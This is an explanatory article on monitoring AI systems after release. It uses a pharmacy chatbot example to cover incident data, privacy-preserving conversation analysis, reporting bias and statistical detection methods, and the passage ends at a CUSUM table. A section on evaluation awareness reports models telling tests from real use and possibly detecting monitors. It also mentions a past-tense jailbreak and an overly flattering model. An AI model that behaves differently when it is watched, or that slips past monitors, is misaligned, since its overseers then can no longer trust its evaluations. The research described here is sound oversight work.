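# Monitoring AI systems after release: tracking real-world harm and withdrawing harmful systems

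## What monitoring after release is and why it is needed

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system, or its effects, once it is in real use. It is done by developers, by the hospitals, companies and public bodies that use AI systems, and by regulators and outside researchers. They watch for outages and falling accuracy, as any software team does, and also for harm to people. If the harm is bad enough, the measurements can be grounds for withdrawing the system.

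Much of the practice comes from medicine, where pharmacovigilance means discovering, evaluating, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of drugs. Alvaro, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, trace its modern form to thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1956 and soon afterwards in more than 50 countries. Cases of a rare limb malformation had appeared in Germany by 1959, but it was not until 1961 that an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, linked such birth defects to the drug in a letter to *The Lancet*. Monitoring is meant to shorten the delay between the first cases of harm and the discovery of their cause. Thalidomide harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, and about 40% of them died.

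### The terms, in one example

Suppose a pharmacy chain adds a chatbot to its app to answer questions about medicines. The chatbot is *deployed* once real customers can use it, even if only one town has access. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". They define *monitoring* as any type of measurement from then on, continuous or not.

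A father asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol to give his baby, and it answers with twice the safe dose. The answer is the chatbot's *output*, and what then happens to the baby is the *outcome*. If the father gives that dose and the baby falls ill, this is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If he reads the label first and gives the right amount, it is a *near miss*. The chatbot's log looks the same in both cases, so a log of answers cannot by itself show how much harm the chatbot does. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats monitoring that extends to health outcomes as a long-term ideal, partly because separate organisations hold the data. In this example, the pharmacy has the conversation, but a hospital has the record of the baby's admission.

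*Exposure* is the amount of use over which one counts harm. Suppose the pharmacy learns of 8 poisonings in March, out of 400,000 conversations about doses, and 12 in April, out of 300,000. The count rose by half, but the rate doubled, from 2 to 4 per 100,000. A pattern like that is a *signal*, which means a reason to investigate, but numbers this small are not yet proof of anything.

*Withdrawal* means making the system unavailable, for a while or for good. The pharmacy can go back to the March version (a rollback), switch the chatbot off while it looks into the cases (a suspension), or retire it. OpenAI did a rollback in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering.

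Definitions of "AI incident" and "post-deployment monitoring" vary. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, propose two kinds of AI incident: attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model, and harm that comes from a system's use or malfunction. From here on, "incident" means the second kind, which includes the poisonings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, use "post-deployment monitoring" more narrowly, for tools such as watermarks that help trace AI-generated content.

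### What tests before release leave open

Developers already test their systems before release, often at length, and for some problems more testing does help. A language model's output usually varies from one run to the next, even on identical input, so a tester who gets one correct answer about the baby's dose has learned little about the next hundred. The tester can address this by asking the same question a hundred times.

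Repeating a test does not reveal problems that the test was not designed to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between models' test results and their behaviour in the world. In one study, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. In another, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The experts infer from this that some harms surface only in deployment. That seems a little strong, since the researchers found the fault through a study of their own, which suggests a weakness in standard benchmarks more than in testing generally. In a more relevant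 example from the same report, medical models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Risks also depend on what a system is connected to. Adding other tools can extend what it can do in unpredictable ways, according to Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. These outside components may include data sources and other automated systems (*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026), and the developer of the underlying model may never see them. If the pharmacy connects its chatbot to customers' prescription records, an incorrect weight in a child's record leads to the wrong dose, and no test of the chatbot alone would have caught the error. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026)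 call existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature because what a system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems downstream of it.

Trials can be too small to reveal rare harms. If each person has a risk *p* of harm, the chance that a trial with *n* people contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Correlation versus Causation*, a study of the painkiller flupirtine, reports that drug approvals rest on data from 3,000 to 6,000 patients or fewer. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 26% among 3,000 patients and 45% among 6,000, and a single case would be hard to distinguish from coincidence. The study cites an estimate that reliably detecting rare reactions would take about 600,000 people exposed for a year.

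The same calculation applies to chatbots, on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. A fault that seriously harmed one user in a million would hurt about a thousand people, and a trial with 3,000 volunteers would miss it more than 99 times out of 100. Software is cheaper to test than drugs, and a developer can run ten million automated conversations over a weekend, but those conversations are based on the developer's idea of what users ask, and no real person acts on the answers.

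A short test also cannot show harms that develop slowly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal modelled on drug safety, lists harms that build up over time and can be observed only through continuous monitoring, including dependency on a chatbot, loss of skills and the replacement of human company. In medicine, doctors took 39 years to realise that aspirin could cause bleeding in the stomach, as Alvaro and colleagues recount.

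The last difficulty, which has no close parallel in drug trials, is that some models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each to see whether they could tell the two apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's closed models the newest did best. These scores may partly reflect the style of the records, because every model that judged records generated by Anthropic's Claude models rated them as more like real use.

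Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell that they are being tested, not whether they act on it. But they cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals that go with test awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. Evaluators have begun to take the problem seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs so often included remarks that it was in a test.

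Monitoring only partly avoids this problem, because a model that can detect a test might also detect a monitor. Rao and colleagues report this concern from both the literature and their workshops. Records of outcomes, such as hospital admission notes, are less vulnerable to it than records of the model's behaviour, because the model does not write them.

### What NIST found

The report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 under the number AI 800-4, is an attempt to map the whole field. It gives three purposes for monitoring:

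- to confirm that a system works reliably and as expected in real conditions;
- to track unforeseen outputs and drift, meaning change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the relation between its outputs and the truth;
- to identify unexpected consequences of putting a system into a new or changing setting.

It also sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column applies them to the pharmacy.

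| Category | NIST's question | What the pharmacy might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of dose answers that match the official leaflet |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers know that no pharmacist wrote the answer |
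| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract other people's prescriptions |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether answers stay within medicines law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether customers stop consulting pharmacists |

The categories are based on workshop discussions and published papers, not on measurement. NIST's staff drafted them from 23 papers, with suggestions from three language models, and then presented the draft to practitioners at three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops drew 33, 26 and 157 people from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme and revised the categories to fit, then did the same with excerpts from the papers, which by then numbered 87. Human factors made up a larger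 share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while the reverse was true of security. NIST suggests this may be a sign that researchers have neglected how people and systems interact.

Rao and colleagues mainly found that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring are still "nascent", although practitioners agree that monitoring is necessary. Participants said they had no trusted standards to monitor against and often did not know what to measure. The correct answers needed to check a system's output arrive late or never, and each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The study is good evidence of what practitioners feel they are missing, but it does not show how well any particular method works. Its literature search stopped in June 2025, so it predates more than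 a year of new systems.

The table only partly covers the poisonings. A functionality check would count wrong answers, but there is no row for the number of sick children, because the report treats incident monitoring as a technique that cuts across the categories and discusses it only briefly. The report deliberately limits its scope to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models. Even the category of large-scale impacts concerns properties of the system that have wide effects.

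Stein and colleagues define monitoring more broadly. They want data on how companies build models into products and how people use those products, as well as on impacts and incidents, including near misses and social indicators such as employment rates and income disparity. Measurements close to the system are easy to attribute to it but can miss the harm. A national rise in paracetamol poisoning is certainly harm, but it might have nothing to do with the chatbot. The broader definition is the right one for deciding whether to withdraw a system, because the case for withdrawal rests on what happened to people, but linking the harm to the system then takes a great deal of work.

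### From data to withdrawal

Monitoring after release involves six steps: collecting data, detecting a rise in harm, finding the cause, forecasting what will happen next, deciding what to do, and withdrawing the harmful system. Most failures are easier to understand as one step not providing what the next step needs.

Monitoring starts with collecting data, and this step is the hardest to repair afterwards. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody recorded it from the start. If the pharmacy kept its complaints but never counted its conversations, it cannot later calculate the rate of complaints per conversation.

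Detection needs that rate and an expected rate to compare it with. Participants at NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had set such baselines, and how far a system should depart from one before somebody has to act. Detection also has to show which version of the system, which users and which dates are involved, so that investigators can look for the cause. An average can hide harm to one group. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the example of a jump in the length of chatbot sessions, which may be healthy engagement in adults and a sign of dependency in adolescents.

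A forecast multiplies the rate of harm by future exposure. At 4 poisonings per 100,000 conversations, 500,000 conversations next month would mean about 20 poisonings. This assumes that the cause of the harm stays the same. If the error affects only babies, the forecast should use the number of questions about babies, which may rise in winter. Deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot then requires two forecasts, one with it and one without it, because parents who lose it will still have to find out the dose somewhere else. A decision to withdraw must name the version to remove, and whoever carries it out must have control over the copies.

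The steps do not always run in this order. *The Watchtower Imperative* proposes escalating cases by severity instead of count, so that one grave incident could trigger action that many trivial ones would not. Acting on a harm may not require fully understanding its cause either. Thalidomide left the market once clinical and population data had confirmed its association with birth defects. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) notes that pharmacologists can establish a drug's effect without fully understanding its mechanism.

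The same paper cautions against relying too heavily on the comparison with drugs, because a drug has a stable chemical composition, while AI systems change and depend on their setting. Reports about the same tablet can accumulate for years, but if a developer updates a chatbot every month, each version gets only a month of use, and a rare harm may not show up before the next version replaces it.

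A hosted AI system is easier to withdraw than a drug, because its operator can switch it off centrally and has no stock to collect from shops and homes. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lack this advantage. Participants at NIST's workshops called them "impossible to retract". Even if monitoring detects harm and leads to a decision to withdraw such a model, the developer cannot switch off the copies people have already downloaded.

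## Where data on real-world effects come from

No single organisation can trace a harm from an AI system to the person it injured. In the case of the baby's overdose, the pharmacy has the conversations and the hospital has the admission records. The company whose servers run the language model can see that the pharmacy is a customer and how much text it sends, and only the father knows whether he followed the advice.

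### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues divide post-release information into three kinds: how models get into products, how people use those products, and what happens as a result. *Safe beyond sale*, an earlier essay by two of them (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), sets out who holds each kind.

*Integration information* covers which applications and industries use a model, and how much. The companies whose servers run the model, called hosts, usually have this information. The host may be the developer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, or a cloud company, as Microsoft is for the French model Mistral Large. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask hosts for total volume, volume by industry and region, and minutes of downtime per month. Exposure, the denominator of any harm rate, comes largely from figures like these. They can also reveal a shared weakness. If most large employers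 screen CVs with the same two or three models, a bias in one of them affects the same applicant at many companies.

*Use information* is what people type, what the system answers, which tools it calls and what feedback users give. The application's developer has all of this. The host's servers process the same text, but customers often expect the host not to look at it.

*Impact and incident information* covers injuries, near misses and slower changes such as job losses. Users, hospitals, insurers, police forces and courts each hold some of it, as do people who never used the system. A job applicant rejected by a CV-screening model may not know that a model was used, and so may have no reason to report it.

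Answering most of the useful questions requires at least two of the three. Calculating a harm rate requires incident and exposure figures for the same months. Finding out whether the chatbot contributed to a particular poisoning requires both the hospital record and the conversation, because a doctor can treat the patient without learning about the chatbot, and the conversation log does not show what happened to the patient. Once someone confirms the fault, integration information shows which other products run the same version of the model.

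The most direct way to link records is person by person, with consent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with privacy-preserving summaries of how they use Claude. Comparing totals gives weaker evidence, but totals are far easier to get. Stein and colleagues propose comparing regional AI use with regional economic outcomes, and they expect such combinations of data to support causal conclusions. That is optimistic for regional totals, since places that adopt AI early tend to differ from the rest in income, age and many other ways. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues think AI companies could supply something similar, voluntarily or under a legal duty. They note that a voluntary scheme would over-represent companies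 on good terms with the government.

### How a developer studies conversations without reading them

Developers of popular chatbots hold the largest stores of use information, and they have two reasons not to have staff read through it. The conversations are private, and there are millions of new messages every day. Anthropic's solution was a tool called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described in detail. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights, and it still works in much the same way:

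1. An analyst chooses a sample of conversations and writes a list of questions to ask about each one, such as what the user wants done and whether Claude ever disagrees.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the questions, under instructions to leave out private details. Simple facts, such as the number of messages, need only an ordinary program.
3. For multiple-choice questions the tool just counts the answers. For open-ended ones, another model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
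4. An algorithm called *k*-means sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It picks *k* central points, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
5. The tool discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. Claude reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
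7. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

The analyst gets titles, descriptions and counts, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones, but no conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. If the pharmacy had a tool like this, it might find a group called "Advise parents on medicine doses for babies", see how fast the group was growing, and add a question about whether each answer went above the dose on the label.

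To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics and had it identify the topics. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The failures were mostly long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some subjects. The team also audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

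These checks concerned topics, and it is harder to judge whether a conversation was harmful. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states that the published accuracy figures do not apply to questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, and it strongly advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. If an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem in every one, even when nothing went wrong. The instructions for writing group titles also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a correct answer given without caveats can end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups.

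Anthropic recommends using fixed categories for counting, including an option such as "nothing notable", and keeping the open-ended groups for exploring what each category contains. The pharmacy should therefore ask whether the dose was above the label's maximum, with "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" as the possible answers, and have a pharmacist check some of the answers by hand.

Anthropic's safety staff use a different version of Clio that omits the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised people trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also compared Clio's groups with the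 output of Anthropic's existing safety filters. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text and often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as dangerous.

The tool has limits that better models will not remove. Tamkin and colleagues point out that it covers only what happens in conversations, not what people do afterwards, and finds only patterns shared by many conversations. At the pharmacy's April rate of 4 poisonings per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would include about ten that ended in a poisoning. Ten is probably too few for the tool to keep as a group, and their text would not distinguish them from conversations in which the parent checked the label.

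Until recently, only the company's own staff could choose the research questions. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received only grouped results. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that could help rule-breakers, but had no other say over what they published. The Stanford team found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The finding is useful for monitoring because it is hard to judge risk from the total number of conversations without knowing how many could hurt somebody.

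The pilot also showed that when researchers cannot read the conversations they study, they cannot open a few to check whether a badly worded question has put them in the wrong category. Anthropic's analysts deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside teams could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude does, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withdrew the results of one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording was at fault.

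### What privacy and secrecy cost

Almost every privacy measure in these tools also removes something an investigator would want. Minimum group sizes hide rare events. Each study in the pilot drew a new random sample, so researchers could not follow one person over several months, as they would need to do to see somebody becoming dependent on a chatbot. The 2024 version of Clio did not allow analysis by geography, so nobody could have compared its groups with hospital admissions in a particular region.

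The protections are not perfect. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and found that private details could leak through its layers of protection. Anthropic acknowledges this risk but considers it impractical to exploit. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published results and failed, although it did link one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but remove more of the rare patterns from the results.

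Logs are also useful only if the provider has kept them. Many businesses buy access to models under *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not store their prompts and answers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended that option for two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to its help page *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds, and then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. The company says it does this because some kinds of misuse can be detected only across many requests. Automated systems review the stored text by default. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore requires customers to agree to share data with the developer before they can use certain models.

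Businesses objected, and Anthropic changed the rule within three months. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* nevertheless presents the change as a full reversal. OpenAI has announced a system meant to monitor for safety without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

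A 30-day retention period suits Anthropic's stated purpose of catching misuse, but it is short for investigating injuries. A baby who takes too much paracetamol will be in hospital within days, but the parents may not think to mention the chatbot until weeks later, when the conversation may be gone. For harms that build up over a year, such as dependency, 30 days of logs are of little use. Some of this loss is avoidable, because counts are much less sensitive than text. The pharmacy can keep the monthly number of dose questions for each version of its chatbot indefinitely, without keeping customers' messages.

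Commercial secrecy also limits the data. Usage figures by industry or region would show competitors gaps in the market, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when publication would serve the public. Pratt and Tanjaya's review for the non-profit Partnership on AI, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, found that model providers collect some information on impacts but generally do not share it, even in summary.

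Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to publish how much misuse they detect gives them a reason to detect less, and that the figures may help attackers. But promising companies full confidentiality has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries.

### Public collections of incidents

Because so little data comes from companies, outsiders have built their own lists of AI incidents from public sources. Rao and colleagues name three: the AI Incident Database, which Partnership on AI helped to found; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation; and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

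These three AI incident trackers count different things. In the AI Incident Database, people submit reports, usually news articles, and editors group all the reports about one event as a single incident, so thirty articles about the same car crash make one incident. The OECD's monitor uses software to search the news and group related articles. It includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, as well as actual harm. The MIT tracker mostly reclassifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, using a language model to sort them by type of risk and severity. The same event can therefore appear in all three, and adding up their totals would count it several times.

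The classifications are limited by the information in the articles they are based on. A reporter may describe an injury in detail but leave out which version of the model was involved, and neither an editor nor a language model can add that later.

A bigger problem is that the collections depend on what journalists choose to report. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Journalists favour harms that are new or dramatic, or that involve a famous company. News outlets around the world covered the first lawyer to cite a court case that a chatbot had invented, but after hundreds of such cases a new one gets little coverage, so the number of entries can level off while the harm keeps growing. The number can also jump because a newspaper has hired a reporter to cover AI. A baby who spends two nights in hospital and recovers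 will probably not appear in any of the collections.

Incident collections are still useful. An investigator who suspects that a chatbot gives bad dosing advice can look for similar cases in other products and see how they came about, and a company can check whether its tests cover harms that have already happened elsewhere. But the collections don't record how much each system is used, so they can show that a kind of harm occurs but not how often, or whether one system is worse than another.

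### Surveys, donated logs and official records

Surveys can reach people who would never report anything. They can also record exposure and outcome for the same person, which few data sources do. For example, a researcher can ask a random sample of parents whether they used a chatbot for a medicine dose, what they did next and whether the child became ill. But surveys cannot measure rare harms. At the April rate, 10,000 parents who had each asked the pharmacy's chatbot one question would have an expected 0.4 poisonings among them, so a survey of them would most likely find none. Surveys are better for common, milder effects, such as following advice that turned out to be wrong or seeing friends less often. Even then, people forget, and they may blame the wrong cause.

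Donated logs are conversations that users have agreed to share. WildChat, the best-known collection, has about a million, and researchers can read every one, which Anthropic's tool prevents. But volunteers are not typical users. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators, and that another public collection, LMSYS-1M-Chat, has more conversations in which people are testing what a model can do. Stein and colleagues add that users' knowledge that they are sharing may itself change the sample. People who ask a chatbot about an overdose or an affair are unlikely to donate those conversations, which are the ones safety researchers would most like to have.

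Official records are the best source of true outcomes, mainly because people make them for other purposes. A doctor notes a baby's paracetamol level to treat the baby, and neither the chatbot's developer nor its critics influence the number. However, a hospital record normally has no field for "followed advice from an AI system", so somebody has to ask. To study the poisonings, researchers would start with all the babies admitted for paracetamol overdose in the region, ask the parents how they decided on the dose, and, with their consent, find the matching conversations in the pharmacy's log. They would have to start before the pharmacy or its model provider deleted the text.

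Road crashes are easier to track because a serious crash causes damage at a specific time and place, police and insurers usually record it, and the vehicle often stores what its software was doing. Distance driven is a natural measure of exposure. Minor collisions still go unreported, so comparisons are most reliable for crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

Court records take longer to appear and are far fewer, but they can give outsiders more detail than any other source, because a court can order a company to hand over complete conversations and internal emails. However, a complaint contains one side's allegations, and many cases end in a confidential settlement before anyone has tested those allegations. Suing also requires money and a lawyer, so court records are no better than news archives for estimating how common a harm is.

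### Why more reports need not mean more harm

Most companies will not have a study of hospital records. They will have complaints, and the temptation is to divide complaints by uses and compare the results. Suppose System A has 40 reports of harm in 100 million uses, and System B has 10 reports in 5 million. By the raw count, A looks four times worse. By the rate, B looks five times worse. Neither need be true:

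| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 5 million |
| Reports of harm | 40 | 10 |
| Reports per million uses | 0.4 | 2 |
| Share of harms that people report | 10% | 50% |
| Actual harms | 400 | 20 |
| Actual harms per million uses | 4 | 4 |

The reported rate of harm is the true rate multiplied by the share of harms that people report. If systems A and B are equally dangerous but B's users are five times as likely to report harm, B's reported rate will be five times A's. This could easily happen if A is a free app with a complaints address at the bottom of a long page and B is a hospital tool used by nurses who have a reporting form and a duty to fill it in.

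For decades, doctors and patients have reported only some of the drug side effects they notice, and they report more when a drug is new or in the news. AI companies should expect the same problem with reports of harm from their systems, and probably a worse one, since a doctor at least knows which drug the patient took and where to send the report.

The share can also change over time. If System A's developer adds a prominent button for reporting harm and the share rises from 10% to 30%, the number of reports rises from 40 to 120, even though the same number of people are hurt. This is a good reason not to rank companies by their complaints, since a company that makes reporting easy looks more dangerous than one that makes the form hard to find.

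Correcting for this requires estimating the share of harms that people report, using a second source that does not depend on complaints. Suppose researchers search hospital records and find 50 people whom System A harmed, and the company had heard from 5 of them. The share is then about 10%, so 40 reports would correspond to about 400 harms. This assumes that hospital patients are as likely to complain as everyone else who was harmed. They are probably more likely to, which would put the share for milder injuries below 10% and the true total above 400. Even a rough estimate is much better than no correction, which amounts to assuming that people report the same share of harms for both systems.

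The denominators need the same care, because a "use" of A might be one question while a "use" of B is an afternoon's session with an agent. An organisation's own figures also leave out some use. Participants at NIST's workshops mentioned employees who have an approved AI tool at work but ask a chatbot certain questions through a personal account. Any resulting harm happens at the employer, but the use is counted in someone else's figures.

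### Applications built on another company's model, and open-weight models

The pharmacy has its own log, but the developer of the model behind its chatbot is in a worse position. Rao and colleagues cite a finding from the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a regular survey of developers' openness, that developers do not know how their models are used unless the companies deploying them monitor that use and report it. Anthropic's pilot included no data from business customers or from companies that reach Claude through its programming interface, so if the pharmacy's chatbot ran on Claude, its conversations would not have been in any of the three studies. But Anthropic does run its safety version of the tool on some traffic that comes directly through that interface.

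Pratt and Tanjaya describe the resulting deadlock. Model providers may lack the data, while application developers have it but may be unable to share it because of privacy rules or competition. Without agreed responsibilities, each side can blame the other. This matters most for rare harms. Suppose forty pharmacy chains use the same model, the model makes the same mistake about babies' doses in all of them, and each chain learns of one poisoning. To each chain, the poisoning looks like an isolated accident. Only somebody who could see all forty cases would recognise a fault in the model, and at present usually nobody can. To fix this, each chain would only need to send the model provider the number of dose questions, the number of suspected poisonings and the model version it was running, without sharing any conversations.

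With open-weight models, there may be nobody to receive usage data. If a company runs such a model on rented servers, the cloud provider has a record of the volume, but no outsider has any record when a hospital or a hobbyist runs it on their own machine. Stein and colleagues describe these hosts as too small and scattered for anyone to collect their data at scale, and Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anybody tracks and shares how people use open models. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one downloaded copy may serve a million customers through an app and another may never be run. People also modify open models and publish them under new names, so any list of products that contain a particular model is incomplete. Watermarks in text could help to trace it to a model, but users can often remove them easily.

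For open-weight models, the remaining evidence comes mostly from where the harm occurs, in surveys, hospital notes and court cases in which someone knows which model was running. These sources can show that a model hurt someone, but without data on how much the model is used, they can't show whether it causes one injury in ten thousand uses or one in a billion.

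## How a rise in harm is detected

Detecting a rise in harm means comparing the number of cases found with the number expected. When the harm is rare, both numbers are usually zero, and a company that has found no cases will be tempted to call its system safe.

### What a clean record is worth

The pharmacy has learned of poisonings but, so far, of no deaths. If each answer about a dose carries a small risk *p* of leading to a death, the chance of no deaths in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in a drug trial. A large *p* would make a clean record very unlikely, so the pharmacy can reject any value of *p* that puts this chance below 5%. The largest value it cannot reject satisfies

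(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* uses without a case, one can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 answers without a death, the pharmacy can rule out a risk above one in a thousand. Ruling out a risk above one in a million takes three million answers without a death, or seven and a half months at March's level of use.

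This assumes that the pharmacy would have heard about a death. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the pharmacy learns of only a share *d* of deaths, its clean record bounds *d* × *p* rather than *p*, so the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*dn*). If *d* is 10%, ruling out a risk of one in a million takes 30 million answers, or more than six years, and if *d* is 1%, it takes 300 million answers.

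*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

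Any large fleet will have a fatal crash eventually, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. With *x* deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and safer cars would take longer.

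They concluded that test drives alone cannot establish safety before release. Monitoring after release can gather miles more easily because customers do the driving, but frequent updates mean that fewer miles are driven on any one version of the software.

More common harms take far less data to assess. Human driving results in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be good evidence that self-driving cars injure people no more often. It therefore makes sense to watch milder injuries and near misses as well as deaths, though *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds no widely adopted system for tracking near misses with AI. Milder harms are an imperfect substitute for data on deaths because they may have different causes, so an update could prevent most minor collisions without fixing a fault that kills pedestrians.

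### Looking every week

The pharmacy's poisonings went from 8 in 400,000 conversations to 12 in 300,000 in April. If the true rate had been the same in both months, April would have had at least 12 of the 20 cases about 9% of the time. The usual convention is to require less than 5%, so this does not yet count as evidence of a rise. An analyst would naturally look again the next week and the week after.

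If the analyst tests each week's new data, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. After two or three false alarms, people stop paying attention.

Raising the number of cases needed in a single week to trigger an alarm reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a week, which normally lead to two poisonings. If the alarm goes off only in weeks with seven or more poisonings, the pharmacy will get a false alarm about once in four years. But if the true rate doubles to four a week, the alarm will take nine weeks on average to go off. The rule is slow because it ignores the counts from earlier weeks.

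A better method, which engineers developed for factory quality control, keeps a running total. It is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and it works like this:

1. Choose the normal number of cases per week, μ₀, and the number that would be bad enough to want to catch quickly, μ₁. Here μ₀ = 2 and μ₁ = 4.
2. Calculate an allowance, *k* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀). Here this is 2/0.69, or 2.9, which the pharmacy can round to 3.
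3. Each week, add the new cases *x* to the running total and subtract the allowance. If the result is below zero, set it to zero. As a formula, *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. Here *h* = 5.

In a normal week the total falls back towards zero, because two cases are fewer than the allowance of three. If the rate has doubled, it climbs by about one a week. Six slightly bad weeks might go as follows:

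| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonings | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
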